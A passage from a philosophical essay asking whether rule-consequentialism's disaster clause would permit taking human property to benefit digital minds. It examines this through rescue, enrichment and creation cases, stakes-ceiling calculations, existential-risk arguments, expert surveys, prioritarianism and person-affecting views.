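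If she is right, breaking the rule is neither definitely permissible nor definitely forbidden in a range of hard cases. The ideal code can allow for these cases because it includes dispositions to feel guilt and to blame others, as well as rules about what to do. In a hard case, it might be inappropriate to blame John whatever he did, but appropriate for him to feel regret. Hooker likewise suspects that people would distrust a theory that specified exactly how bad things must get before an abhorrent act becomes permissible.

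A vague threshold is less attractive for taking property than for torture. Woollard accepts that sharp lines are sometimes useful, as with the 70 mph speed limit on the M3 motorway, which helps drivers avoid driving dangerously and makes penalties fairer. She thinks an exact number of torture victims would not help in these ways, because few people regularly face such choices. If digital minds became common, however, people would often be able to support more of them by taking somebody else's resources. The companies that built them would be tempted to treat too many situations as disasters, and owners would want to know when their property could be taken. Woollard allows that the ideal code could include an exact number if there were good reasons for one, and these might be good enough. But companies could manipulate an exact number. If the threshold were 40,001 endangered minds, a company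 with only 30,000 could make enough copies to reach it.

### The same reason above and below the line

Making the line vague does not explain why anything changes when people cross it, which is part of what Arneson wanted to know. Woodard considers a series of cases in which you have promised to celebrate a friend's birthday and can prevent some harm only by breaking the promise. The harm grows from tiny to disastrous over the series. He thinks that in every case you have both a reason to keep the promise and a reason to prevent the harm. The reason to prevent the harm becomes stronger as the harm grows, until it outweighs the reason to keep the promise.

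Woodard thinks that "Keep promises" identifies a kind of reason in the ideal code, whereas "Prevent disasters" marks the cases in which the ordinary reason to prevent harm overrides other reasons. The code would need a weaker rule about preventing harm anyway, because people can often prevent it without giving anything up. He doubts that the disaster clause introduces a special reason that applies only to disasters, with ordinary beneficence covering smaller harms. If it did, one kind of reason would have to replace another at exactly the point where breaking a promise became permissible, and a rule-consequentialist would have to explain both changes.

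On this view, a near-disaster matters almost as much as a disaster. Someone who took an estate to save slightly too few digital minds would act wrongly, but she would have a good and nearly sufficient reason. This removes the most puzzling part of Arneson's question, since the moral reasons need not change sharply at the threshold. The view does not explain why the reason against stealing is strong enough to outweigh a large harm. To explain this, a rule-consequentialist still needs Kahn's comparison between a code that allows the theft and one that does not, even if it yields no exact number.

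Woodard's cases, like the rescue case, all involve preventing harm. In the creation case, leaving the estate with its owners would not harm any digital mind, so the reason to take it would have to be a reason to promote welfare. Woodard quotes Hooker as saying there is always some moral reason to do that, but this leaves open whether such a reason could ever be strong enough to trigger the disaster clause when there is no harm to prevent.

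### Two descriptions of a disaster

Hooker has described disasters in two ways that suggest different answers. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which he revised in January 2023, restricts the disaster clause to cases with "a very much larger difference in the amounts of expected value" at stake, as did the 2008 version. On the value-gap reading of this phrase, a disaster is any outcome very much worse than the alternative, whether because people suffer or because they miss out on something good.

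In his 2020 chapter, Hooker gives "a death or long-lasting misery" as examples of disasters that would justify breaking a fairly minor promise. These examples suggest a grave-harm reading, on which a disaster is something terrible that happens to someone. In ordinary life, this reading and one that defines a disaster as a great loss of well-being rarely give different results, because a death or years of misery usually involves such a loss.

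Neither passage is a definition. In the encyclopedia entry, Hooker is distinguishing the clause from act-consequentialism. He says the clause applies only if the difference in value is large, but he does not claim that every large difference is enough. The chapter gives only examples, and a longer list might have included missed gains.

Two of Hooker's remarks support the grave-harm reading. In the chapter, he allows a slight difference in value to trigger the clause in rare cases, which would be impossible if a disaster were simply a very large difference in value. In his book, in a passage that Woodard quotes, he writes that good people would break a small promise to prevent "a huge loss to someone", which suggests that he had a victim in mind. But this evidence is weak, since he was not writing about super-beneficiaries in either place.

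The ordinary meaning of "disaster" cannot settle the matter either. If Kahn and Woollard are right, the word is a label for whatever the ideal code would let people break a rule to prevent. Even if failing to create happy minds is not a disaster in ordinary English, it doesn't follow that the ideal code would protect the estate. That would require showing that a clause limited to grave harms would be better for people to internalise than one that also covered missed gains.

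If digital minds matter as much as the rescue case assumes, the disaster clause permits someone to take the estate on either reading. If the owners keep it, 120,000 existing minds will face deletion or misery, which is a grave harm on an enormous scale. The difference in value is also very large. The estate would provide 120,000 good years, while the owners, who would survive on their savings, would lose less than the 1,000 human life-years the estate could support.

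In the enrichment case, the difference in value is just as large, so on the value-gap reading the loss may well be a disaster. On the grave-harm reading it probably is not, since the digital minds will be secure and happy whatever happens to the estate. But each of the 120 minds would miss about a thousand good years, which someone might think is as bad for them as an early death.

The readings differ most in the creation case. If the ideal code counts the welfare of minds that would not otherwise exist, 120,000 good years are again at stake, and the value-gap reading may again permit someone to take the estate. On the grave-harm reading, there is no disaster, because no digital minds will exist to suffer or die if the owners keep the estate.

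## The case that lost digital welfare is a disaster

Anyone who considers the loss a disaster even in the creation case has to explain how a missed gain can be a disaster. The best explanation starts from the fact that rule-consequentialists choose the ideal code by comparing expected well-being, and a unit of well-being that people miss out on lowers the total as much as a unit they lose. This assumes that the total includes minds that would not otherwise exist, which some philosophers dispute. If Kahn and Woollard are right that a disaster is whatever the ideal code would let people break a rule to prevent, a large enough missed gain should qualify, as it does on the value-gap reading. A disaster clause limited to grave harms would do less good than a wider one unless the limit had some benefit of its own, such as greater assurance.

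The idea that a missed gain can justify theft is easier to accept when the theft is small. Suppose an inventor has died and left her only notebook on an island that is about to flood. It contains the design for a cheap tool that would make a million people's work much more pleasant, though it would not cure or prevent anything. The only way to fetch it is to take a stranger's boat for an hour without permission. Most people would probably think this permissible, even though losing the notebook would leave everyone as they are now. On Hooker's scale, a larger theft needs a larger disaster to justify it, so if a missed gain can justify taking a boat, a much larger one might justify taking an estate. An opponent can reply that the million workers already exist, which makes the notebook more like the enrichment case than the creation case.

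Hooker limits how much people must sacrifice to prevent disasters, but he makes an exception, which Woollard quotes, for cases in which nothing else would achieve "some good on the order of" saving a large part of the human race. He was thinking of saved lives, but the phrase refers to the size of the good, which leaves room for another kind of gain if it is big enough. This is only indirect evidence about property, since the limit concerns what people must give up themselves.

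### Existential catastrophe without extinction

Philosophers who study the long-term future call the largest missed gains existential catastrophes. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as a threat either to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life too early or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for a good future. An existential catastrophe is the event threatened, and since losing that potential is enough, it can happen without anybody dying.

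Bostrom quotes Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger gap is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the gap between the two wars was very much larger, because the second war would also prevent what might be a billion years of civilisation. The people who would have lived in those years would never exist, so nobody would suffer from the loss of that future. If Parfit is right, most of what makes extinction so bad is a missed gain, and a disaster clause that covered only harms to victims would leave it out.

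The potential loss is enormous. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, there could be at least 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length. If humans settled the rest of the accessible universe, he puts the lower bound at 10³⁴ years of biological life. If most minds ran on computers instead, it would be 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10²⁰ times as much.

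This potential could also be lost without extinction. In what Bostrom calls "flawed realization", a civilisation develops technology close to the best possible but permanently uses it so badly that it achieves only a small part of the attainable value. His examples include a future in which minds are far less happy than they could have been, and one with much less conscious experience than a better use of resources would have produced. If super-beneficiaries were possible, a future in which humans kept nearly everything and lived comfortably might fit this description. Shulman and Bostrom write that failing to create super-beneficiaries would be an existential catastrophe according to many views on which it is important to create good new lives.

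Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue more generally in *No Easy Eutopia* that a future full of contented people could still miss most of what was possible. Our descendants could affect about 20 billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to resources, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one twenty-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. They add that the very best uses of resources may be far better than almost all the others. If so, even a civilisation of free and happy beings across the whole universe could fall far short of the best feasible future.

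None of this shows that the loss is a disaster in the rule-consequentialist's sense. Bostrom points out that the definition of an existential catastrophe doesn't require it to be bad. He also assumes in his calculation that a life not yet created is worth as much as an existing life of the same length and quality, which an opponent would deny.

He does have a partial answer for people who are undecided. Someone who is unsure whether biodiversity is valuable in itself, but sure that losing it would not be good, has some reason to prevent an event that would reduce biodiversity and have no other effect that matters. Similarly, someone who is unsure whether it matters if happy digital minds come to exist would have some reason to create them if no one had to give anything up. But the owners would have to give up their estate to create them, so the strength of that reason also matters.

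It also does not follow that any particular estate must change hands soon. A flawed realisation is permanent by definition, and Bostrom considers even a delay of several million years brief compared with how long civilisation could last. If the owners kept their estate for another century while scientists worked out which machines were conscious, civilisation would lose hardly any of its long-term potential. The catastrophe would be a permanent arrangement that kept nearly all resources in inefficient use. A property rule with no ceiling could help to maintain such an arrangement, because every new generation is supposed to internalise the ideal code. The rule would then protect inefficient uses for as long as owners refused to sell or give anything away.

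### What experts expect

Bostrom's figures mostly concern the very distant future. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, provide some evidence about the coming decades. In February and March 2025 they surveyed 67 people: 18 digital minds researchers, 18 people working on AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specialist knowledge. They defined a digital mind as any computer that can have subjective experiences, but told participants to consider only those with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare.

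Participants gave a median probability of 90 per cent that such minds are possible in principle and 73 per cent that someone will eventually create one. The median probability of someone creating one was 20 per cent by 2030, 40 per cent by 2040, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100.

They also estimated how quickly the population would grow, on the assumption that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040. The question was how long it would take for all digital minds together to have as much capacity for welfare as a given number of humans:

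| Capacity equal to that of | Median years after the first digital mind |
|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 |
| 1 million humans | 2 |
| 1 billion humans | 5 |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 |

A trillion is roughly 120 times the present human population. One reason to expect such fast growth was that the computers used to train the first digital mind could then run many copies of it. But some participants thought that reaching this level would take centuries or never happen. Even excluding the "never" answers, the mean estimate for reaching the equivalent of a trillion humans was almost 500 years.

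A broader sample would probably have given results less favourable to digital minds. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that they probably overrepresented people who find digital minds plausible or important, and most participants had some connection to communities that take the possibility seriously, such as effective altruism. Other surveys are mixed. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers when AI systems might have subjective experience, and the median answers were similar, at 25 per cent by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100. But *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) cites a survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers in which only 39 per cent of respondents included future AI systems among the groups with some conscious members. That survey was mainly about infants, and it did not let respondents answer "unsure".

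It is also unclear what counts as a digital mind. Caviola and Saad considered telling participants where one digital mind ends and another begins, but could not find a suitable criterion. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026) gives the example of one model on one group of processors that talks to users as a hundred different virtual friends. Shiller counts such systems by the roles they play for users. He estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the estimate is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. But he includes any system with enough outward signs of a mind, such as stable goals and a consistent personality, whether or not it feels anything.

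Minds with a large capacity for welfare also have a large capacity for suffering. When Caviola and Saad asked whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative overall ten years after the first one, the average answer was only slightly above neutral, and about a fifth of respondents expected it to be negative. Taking an estate to run more such minds might therefore do harm.

Participants were sceptical about super-beneficiaries, but Caviola and Saad use the term more narrowly than Shulman and Bostrom do. They asked participants what share of all digital welfare would belong to individuals with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare, and the median answer was 7.5 per cent. A digital mind with an ordinary capacity for welfare would still be a super-beneficiary in Shulman and Bostrom's sense if it could live well on a hundredth of the resources a human needs. The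 estate example requires only minds of this kind.

The case for taking property depends mainly on how much extra welfare taking it would produce, and none of these forecasts measures that. Shiller expects the number of digital minds to depend mainly on demand, since he thinks there will probably be enough computing power for most purposes. If so, giving an estate to a company that makes virtual friends might add very little welfare, because the company could already run as many as it could sell. The gain would be large only if somebody wanted to run happy minds for the minds' own sake and lacked the resources. The survey therefore makes very high stakes credible but doesn't show that human ownership is preventing the extra welfare.

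### Deriving the ceiling

For property, a simple calculation can carry out Kahn's comparison between a code with an exception and one without it. Suppose the disaster clause let people take property whenever this would bring about a certain very large gain in digital welfare. Five quantities then determine whether the ideal code should include this permission:

- *N* is the number of times a year that people invoke the clause to take property for this reason.
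- *t* is the fraction of those cases that are genuine, in the sense that the promised gain really comes about.
- *L* is the loss to the owners from each taking, whether or not it was genuine.
- *G* is the gain from each genuine taking.
- *d* is the yearly cost to everybody in lost assurance, including any extra effort of teaching the permission.

In a year there are *N* × *t* genuine takings, which together produce *NtG* units of good. The owners lose *NL* and everyone together loses *d*. The permission therefore does more good than harm if *NtG* is greater than *NL* + *d*. Dividing both sides by *Nt* gives the condition:

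*G* > (*L* + *d*/*N*) / *t*

The right-hand side is the stakes ceiling. The ideal code protects the property if the gain is below this ceiling and lets someone take the property if the gain is above it.

Suppose, for illustration, that people invoke the clause ten times a year, the owners lose 100 units in each taking, and lost assurance does 1,000 units of harm a year. If one case in ten is genuine, the ceiling is (100 + 1,000/10) / 0.1, or 2,000 units. The owners lose 1,000 units across the ten takings and everyone else loses another 1,000, so the gain from the one genuine case has to make up for 2,000 units.

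If only one case in a hundred is genuine, the ceiling rises to 20,000 units, because people would have to put up with ten years of takings and insecurity, losing 2,000 units a year, for each genuine gain. A gain of 20,001 units would still be enough. The ceiling rises in proportion to the number of takings per genuine case, but false alarms never remove it as long as some cases are genuine.

There could be many false alarms. Caviola and Saad's participants expected only a minority of systems without experiences to claim persistently that they had them, but a small minority of a very large population can outnumber the real cases. Suppose there were a million conscious systems and a hundred million non-conscious ones, and a tenth of the non-conscious systems claimed to be conscious. Even if every conscious system made the same claim, only one claim in eleven would be true. Some of those conscious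 systems would also be unhappy, or backed by companies that exaggerated what they could do with the money, so *t* would be lower still.

Taking the estate for one year would deprive its owners of at most 1,000 life-years, and the promised gain is 120,000. If lost assurance adds another 1,000 life-years to the loss from each taking, the total loss is at most 2,000. The expected gain is larger than that if *t* is greater than 2,000/120,000, or one in sixty. A code that allowed such takings would therefore do more good than one that forbade them, even if 98 out of every 100 achieved nothing.

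That result may seem reckless, especially as the false alarms might not be spread out evenly. If nobody knows whether a certain kind of computer can support consciousness, there might be a 10 per cent chance that every claim about such computers is genuine and a 90 per cent chance that none is. The expected gain, and therefore the ceiling, is the same as if one claim in ten were genuine, but there would be a 90 per cent chance that the owners had lost their estates for nothing. Rule-consequentialists who rank codes by expected value have to accept this. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy specifies that the probabilities must be rationally justified, so a company's confidence in its own product would not settle them.

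The formula is simpler than any real code could be. It treats all genuine gains as equal, and it holds *t* and *d* fixed even though the clause would probably attract false claims and make people more nervous. Woollard's point about internalisation also applies, because nobody would teach children a ceiling of exactly 2,000 units. Children might instead learn that people may take property only for something vastly more valuable. Even a ceiling this vague would leave some gains clearly above it, and the estate's defenders need a reason to think that no gain in digital welfare could be one of them.

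### Claims that become less credible as they grow

One possible reason is that larger claims deserve less trust. A company can easily overstate the welfare it promises by a factor of ten or more, and it would have a strong motive to do so if a larger promise could win it an estate. One consideration in Caviola and Saad's survey was a "sci-fi penalty", the idea that people should think a population equivalent to a billion or a trillion humans is less likely because it sounds crazy.

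In the example, each taking causes a loss of 200 units once lost assurance is included, so the expected gain *tG* must exceed 200. Suppose that one claim in ten is genuine when companies promise 1,000 units, one in a hundred when they promise 10,000, and one in a thousand when they promise 100,000. The expected gain is then 100 units in each case. If this pattern continued, no promise would be large enough to bring the expected gain above 200, and there would be no ceiling.

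But the pattern has to continue without a break. If credibility instead falls tenfold only when the promise grows a hundredfold, one claim in a hundred might be genuine at 10,000 units and one in a thousand at a million. The expected gain then rises from 100 units to 1,000, and distrust only raises the ceiling from 2,000 to 40,000, where the expected gain passes 200.

Bostrom makes a similar argument about the future as a whole. Even if his estimate of 10⁵⁴ years has only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, he argues, the expected loss from an existential catastrophe is at least 10⁵² years. To bring that below 200 years, the chance would have to be less than 2 in 10⁵². It is hard to see what evidence about computers or physics could justify so much confidence that his estimate is wrong.

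How fast credibility should fall depends on why the promised gain is so large. If a company claims that its digital mind feels pleasure a million times as intense as a human's, the size of the claim is a reason to doubt it. An inspector can check a claim to be able to run a million copies of a mind by counting the processors. She may be only 10 per cent confident that the first copy is conscious, but she has little reason to be less confident about the millionth, since both run the same program on the same kind of machine. Copying can therefore multiply *G* while leaving *t* almost unchanged.

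This reply assumes that a million copies contain a million times as much welfare as one. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy might be another instance of the same person rather than a new one, and Shiller's example of virtual friends shows how a company could inflate the count. But these doubts are about how to count minds, and they need not grow in proportion to the number of processors. They would give an owner good grounds for rejecting wild promises of bliss, but much weaker grounds for rejecting a well-documented plan to run a large number of ordinary minds.

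### Digital minds with property of their own

A weaker property rule could also harm digital minds. They would need hardware and electricity to stay alive, and if they owned these or paid for them from savings, a clause that let people take property for the sake of greater welfare would threaten them.

Even digital minds that use resources efficiently could lose them under a clause that covered missed gains, because a newer model could be more efficient still. The reasoning that justified taking a human's estate to benefit a digital mind might also justify taking that mind's processors to run a newer version. Shulman and Bostrom expect that there will be economic pressure to delete obsolete digital minds and give their hardware to more productive ones, and such a clause would add a moral argument for doing so.

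Insecurity among digital minds would raise *d*. Suppose there are a million of them and each loses a hundredth of a unit a year, perhaps through anxiety or the effort of hiding its savings. This adds 10,000 units to the original 1,000, and with ten takings a year, one of them genuine, the ceiling rises from 2,000 to 12,000. With a hundred million digital minds, the ceiling would be about a million. A large digital population therefore increases the potential gain but can also strengthen the case for secure property.

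Whether the ceiling keeps rising depends on the number of takings, because the formula divides *d* by *N* and a larger population would probably create more occasions to invoke the clause. If there were a hundred million digital minds and a thousand takings a year instead of ten, and each mind still lost a hundredth of a unit, the ceiling would be only about 11,000. It would rise without limit only if insecurity grew faster than the number of takings.

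Digital minds might also be less anxious than humans about losing property. Their designers could make them that way, or a society could limit the clause to human property and persuade digital minds that it would stay limited. Shulman and Bostrom instead suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold rules that protect humans. If such minds cared about human owners' security as well as their own, *d* would be higher. So this escape might protect the estate, but only in a society where digital minds own a good deal of property and feel threatened when humans lose theirs.

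### A limit on total value

The last way to avoid this result is to deny that *G* can grow indefinitely. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view of value bounded if it sets a fixed limit on how valuable a world can be. Suppose that digital minds, however many there were, could never add more than 15,000 units of value to the world, measured in the same units as the owners' losses. If one claim in ten is genuine, the ceiling is 2,000, and the gain can reach it. If one in a hundred is genuine, the ceiling is 20,000, which no gain can reach, so the property rule holds. A bound of this size would protect owners against claims that are very unlikely to be genuine, but not against fairly credible ones.

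Some reluctance to bet on long shots is attractive. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed utopia of a familiar kind, confined to our solar system, with a gamble that has a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future across the universe and otherwise ends in extinction. If value is proportional to resources, the gamble is vastly better, and they admit that this can seem fanatical. The calculation about the estate can seem somewhat fanatical too when it favours a long series of takings that nearly all fail.

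A bound helps the owners only if it applies to the right total. The most natural version limits the value of the whole universe. But the universe is so large, and so likely to contain many other civilisations, that people on Earth could not bring its total much closer to the limit. A short stretch of a curve is almost straight, so within the range people can affect, twice as many happy minds would still add almost exactly twice as much value. *G* could then rise past the ceiling as if there were no bound.

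The estate's defenders would therefore need a fairly low limit on how much difference Earth's civilisation can make. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that such views have serious problems. A low limit could also create a problem for rule-consequentialists by reducing the value of preventing harm. If the world were already close to the limit, saving 120,000 happy minds from deletion would add hardly any value. The disaster clause might then fail to cover even the rescue case, and it would give little protection to humans whose lives were in danger.

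They could avoid part of this problem by counting good and bad things separately, with a ceiling on the good but none on the bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill regard this as perhaps the least implausible kind of bounded view. Preventing misery would keep its full importance in the rescue case, while the gain in the creation case might never reach the ceiling. But tiny amounts of suffering would then matter enormously. A civilisation that filled all 10²² stars within reach could lose more than half of its potential value by producing a single star system's worth of bad things. Even a slight chance that some of the new digital minds would be miserable could therefore be a stronger reason against creating them than the owners' claim to the estate.

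## The case that a missed gain is not a disaster

A defender of the owners can accept that 120,000 good years would be worth a great deal. She needs to show only that the ideal code would let people take an estate to prevent a grave harm, but not to produce an equally large benefit.

Many people react differently to relieving suffering and to adding happiness. In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell imagines a version of Nozick's monster that cannot die and is in constant, immense pain. There is a pile of unowned resources, and anything in it that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare the monster a year of agony. Chappell finds it very plausible that the monster should have all the resources. Nozick's original monster, which is not suffering and would only become happier, provokes the opposite reaction. The digital minds in the rescue case are like the suffering monster,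 and those in the enrichment case are like the happy one.

Chappell grants that the answer is less obvious if people already own the resources, but he thinks a utilitarian could reasonably attribute their reluctance to an unjust bias towards the current owners. A rule-consequentialist can reply that she supports secure property because it makes people in general better off, not because owners deserve what they have.

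### Worse off than what?

To limit the disaster clause to harms, the owners' defender has to say what baseline someone must fall below to be harmed. One possible baseline is how well off they were before. By that measure, if the owners keep the estate in the enrichment case, the digital minds only miss a gain, because they stay as happy as they were. But some of the minds in the rescue case may have been miserable on failing hardware for years. Leaving them there would not make them worse off than before, and a disaster clause that excluded lifelong misery would be hard to defend.

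Another baseline is how well off someone would have been if the estate had been taken. By this baseline, the misery is a harm, because the estate would have ended it. The enrichment case is also a harm, because each of the 120 minds would have had another thousand good years. Only the creation case remains a missed gain, because nobody would exist to be worse off.

The most useful baseline for the owners is a decent minimum, a level of welfare that nobody should fall below. The miserable minds are below it and the happy ones are above it, however many more years they could have had. Deletion does not quite fit, because a deleted mind is dead rather than living badly. Many philosophers think death is bad mainly because it deprives someone of the good life they would otherwise have had, which makes it look like a missed gain. The owners' defender can reply that death ends a life already under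 way, along with the person's plans and friendships, and add it to the harms that the clause covers. The clause then applies to the rescue case even though the owners did not cause the shortage, because it is about preventing disasters, whatever their cause.

A rule-consequentialist also has to show that a code with this limit would do more good than one without it. Her best argument is that the limit gives owners assurance, because emergencies end, and once every existing mind is safe, nothing more needs to be taken. Possible gains do not run out, since more hardware could always support more happy minds. Owners may also accept an emergency clause for the same reason the car owners do, as a kind of insurance, but none of them will ever need somebody to create happy strangers.

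Whether this is enough depends on how frightened people would be. If one claim in ten is genuine, taking the estate for a year has an expected gain of 12,000 life-years and deprives the owners of at most 1,000. Allowing such takings would therefore do more harm than good if each one deprived everybody else of more than 11,000 life-years in lost assurance. In a country of 100 million people, that is just under an hour of good life each, which is not absurd for the first few estates. But if people took a thousand estates a year, everyone would have to lose about forty days of good life every year for the argument to work. That seems far too much, especially for people who own little. Lost assurance is a good reason to limit the clause to grave harms if takings would be rare and alarming, but a much weaker one if they would be common.

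### Extra weight for the worse off

Hooker's formula for the ideal code gives some priority to the worst off. In the rescue case this strengthens the argument for taking the estate, because the digital minds are the worst off. In the other two cases the minds would be at least as happy as the owners, so any priority would seem to go to the owners. (Even this is uncertain in the creation case. If each new mind lived for only a year, it would have far less well-being over its whole life than an owner.)

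The 2008 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates priority for the worst off by counting their welfare five times. The owners' 1,000 life-years would then count as 5,000, still far less than 120,000. Only a weight above 120 would reverse the result, and the highest the entry mentions is 20. Even a weight above 120 might not help the owners, because people with an estate are unlikely to be the worst-off humans. A code that ranked one unit of welfare for the worst off above 120 for anyone else would probably transfer much of the estate to the poor. The entry adds that it is difficult to choose any weight without being arbitrary, and that counting some people's welfare for more may contradict impartiality.

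Smaller weights on losses matter more when claims are doubtful. If each taking causes a total loss of 2,000 life-years, more than one claim in sixty has to be genuine for the permission to be worthwhile. If losses count five times as much as gains, that threshold rises to one in twelve, which would protect the owners from many dubious schemes but not from a well-documented one. If digital minds became ten times cheaper to run, the threshold would fall to one in 120, even with the fivefold weight.

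Priority can also take the form of a limit on what one life can contribute. Suppose that a good year is worth one unit and that no life can add more than 100 units to the total. If one mind received all 120,000 units, only 100 would count, which is less than the 1,000 units that a thousand humans, all well below the limit, would lose. But if 120,000 minds received one unit each, all 120,000 units would count. The limit applies to each life separately, so a company can avoid it by running many minds instead of one.

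Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, shows how general the problem is. He supposes that the resources that support one happy human could support ten digital minds, each with 100 times as much well-being. Without priority for the worse off, those ten lives are worth 1,000 times as much as the human's. If a life's value is the square root of its well-being, each digital mind counts for ten humans, so the ten lives are still worth 100 times as much. Even if well-being above the human maximum counted for nothing, ten lives at the maximum would be better than one.

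A limit on the value of each life helps the owners' case more in the enrichment case, where the benefits go to only 120 minds. Chappell points out that it would seem irrational to trade fifty more good years for a gamble with equal chances of a hundred years and immediate death. One explanation is that the projects that matter most to people fit into a normal lifespan, so further years add little. If a thousand extra years were worth less to each mind than about eight ordinary ones, the total gain would be smaller than the owners' loss of 1,000 life-years. If the owners' loss counted five times, that threshold would rise to about forty-two ordinary years. But digital minds might have projects that take a thousand years. A company could also spread the benefit by using the estate to run 120,000 happy minds twice as fast for a year. Each would then gain only one good year, so the limit would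 make little difference.

Hong himself proposes applying diminishing weight to groups. As the total well-being of all humans or of all digital minds grows, each further gain to that group counts for less, and the value of the world is the sum of the two weighted totals. If he uses square roots again, giving the estate to digital minds would make the world worse once they had more than 14,400 times (the square of 120) as much well-being as humanity. Hong argues from this that humans should keep a share of the world's resources.

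But the weight also applies in the rescue case. Saving 120,000 digital minds from deletion would hardly count if digital minds in general were flourishing. Hong also holds that worlds containing different groups are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. This removes any reason to create the first digital minds. But he admits it also implies that creating a new group by oppressing some existing people would not make the world worse.

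### Many small benefits

Shulman and Bostrom list fast reproduction among the ways digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that this conflates two claims: that one digital mind might get more welfare from a resource than a human would, and that many digital minds might have more total welfare than humans do without any of them using resources better. The objection doesn't apply to the estate example, because its figures come from the low cost of running each mind.

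Chappell finds Nozick's monster distinctively objectionable because a single individual's interests are supposed to override everyone else's. This objection does not help the owners, since in the rescue and creation cases the estate gives each digital mind only one good year, and the owners are outnumbered. Their defender therefore has to argue that many modest benefits cannot justify a serious loss to a few people.

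Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, explores a strict view of this kind, which goes back to the philosopher John Taurek. In Taurek's example, five people each need a fifth of a supply of medicine to survive, and a sixth, David, needs all of it. Most people think it would be better to save the five. Taurek asked for whom it would be better. Each of the five is better off if they get the medicine, and David is better off if he does, but there is nobody for whom five survivors are better than one. Moreno concludes that people who refuse to add up benefits across people probably need not give the far future priority, however many lives it might contain.

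One way to decide without adding up welfare across individuals is to compare what each one stands to gain or lose. In the rescue case, a digital mind faces deletion or misery while an owner would become much poorer, so the mind has more at stake and the clause still applies. The enrichment case depends on how the company spreads the benefit. An extra thousand years for one mind looks like more than any owner would lose, unless extra years are worth very little. One extra year for a mind that is already happy looks like less. The owners therefore need both a limit on what one life can contribute, in case a few minds would gain a lot, and a refusal to add, in case many minds would gain a little.

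But a rule-consequentialist can hardly refuse to add up gains and losses across people when she chooses the code, because her argument for the property rule depends on doing so. In the city of landlords, an exception for lodgers was a bad idea because 100,000 landlords would each lose a twentieth of a unit. Someone who only compared individuals would have to let the lodger take the money, since a friend would gain eleven units, one landlord would lose ten, and nobody else would lose more than a twentieth.

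She could instead add up all the effects when choosing the code, and then choose one that teaches people not to add up small benefits when deciding whether something is a disaster. That is consistent, just as she can count all the effects of theft and then teach people not to steal. But she would have to show that the rule prevents enough mistakes and fear to outweigh the gains lost by following it, which brings back the earlier question about lost assurance.

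If people do add up welfare, it is hard to find a natural place to stop. The review *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* criticises three authors who each argue that many animals and AI systems may deserve much more moral consideration, but then draw fairly modest conclusions. It suggests that their own arguments may support a much larger reduction in the priority given to humans.

### Minds that do not yet exist

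The owners' argument is strongest in the creation case, because if they keep the estate, no digital mind will ever exist to be worse off. Views that make this decisive are called person-affecting, and they often start from the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". Hong distinguishes strong and weak versions. On a strong view, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for somebody. On a weak view, being better for somebody is one consideration among several, so 120,000 happy lives might still make the world better overall.

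A strong view would protect the estate in the creation case but not in the enrichment case. Shulman and Bostrom point out that running a digital mind faster benefits someone who already exists, so even people who care only about existing individuals have to count that benefit.

They also object that strict person-affecting views give people no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Climate policies affect where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so different people are eventually born under each policy. Hong gives a similar example from Parfit. If the present generation conserves its environment, present people have 100 units of well-being and so does a future population. If it exploits the environment, present people have 110 and a different future population has 50. Exploiting seems wrong, but nobody is worse off for it, since the people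 with 50 units would not otherwise have existed.

Mathers replies that someone can reject strict person-affecting views and still be neutral about creating happy people. Such a person might think it matters how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be, but not how many there are. That person could then support climate policy and see no reason to create digital minds.

One of Hong's arguments poses a problem for this position. Suppose that creating a fairly happy mind called Super Siri would leave the world exactly as good as before. A world where Siri is 100 times happier is better than one where she is fairly happy, so it must also be better than the world without her. Creating a very happy mind would therefore improve the world. The only way to avoid this conclusion is to say that worlds with and without Siri are incomparable.

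That would be especially awkward for a rule-consequentialist. She has to rank codes by their effects on every new generation, and different codes would cause different people to be born. If the codes' results were incomparable, no code could be the best. In *Rule Consequentialism and Non-identity*, Mulgan (2009) likewise says he does not see how to combine rule-consequentialism with a person-affecting theory of value.

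It is also hard to explain on strict views why creating someone whose life contains only suffering is wrong, since that person would not otherwise have existed. Asymmetric views avoid this problem by counting bad lives but not good ones. They can protect the owners more than neutrality does. If one in a hundred of the new minds turned out to be miserable, 1,200 miserable life-years would count against creating them, and the 118,800 happy ones would not count in favor. But the same reasoning seems to count against having human children, because any child has some chance of a miserable life. Shulman and Bostrom mention another version, on which people must ensure that the future contains more happiness than suffering overall. If a lot of future suffering were unavoidable, this could require them to create happy minds to offset it.

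*Utilitarianism and Interests* defends a more moderate view: there are reasons to benefit particular individuals and reasons to produce well-being impersonally, and the first kind is sometimes stronger when the amount of well-being is the same. How much stronger it must be to protect the estate depends on how many claims are genuine. If one in ten is, the expected gain is 12,000 life-years against a total loss of 2,000, so the estate is safe if the welfare of uncreated minds counts for less than a sixth as much as that of existing people. If every claim is genuine, it must count for less than a sixtieth as much.

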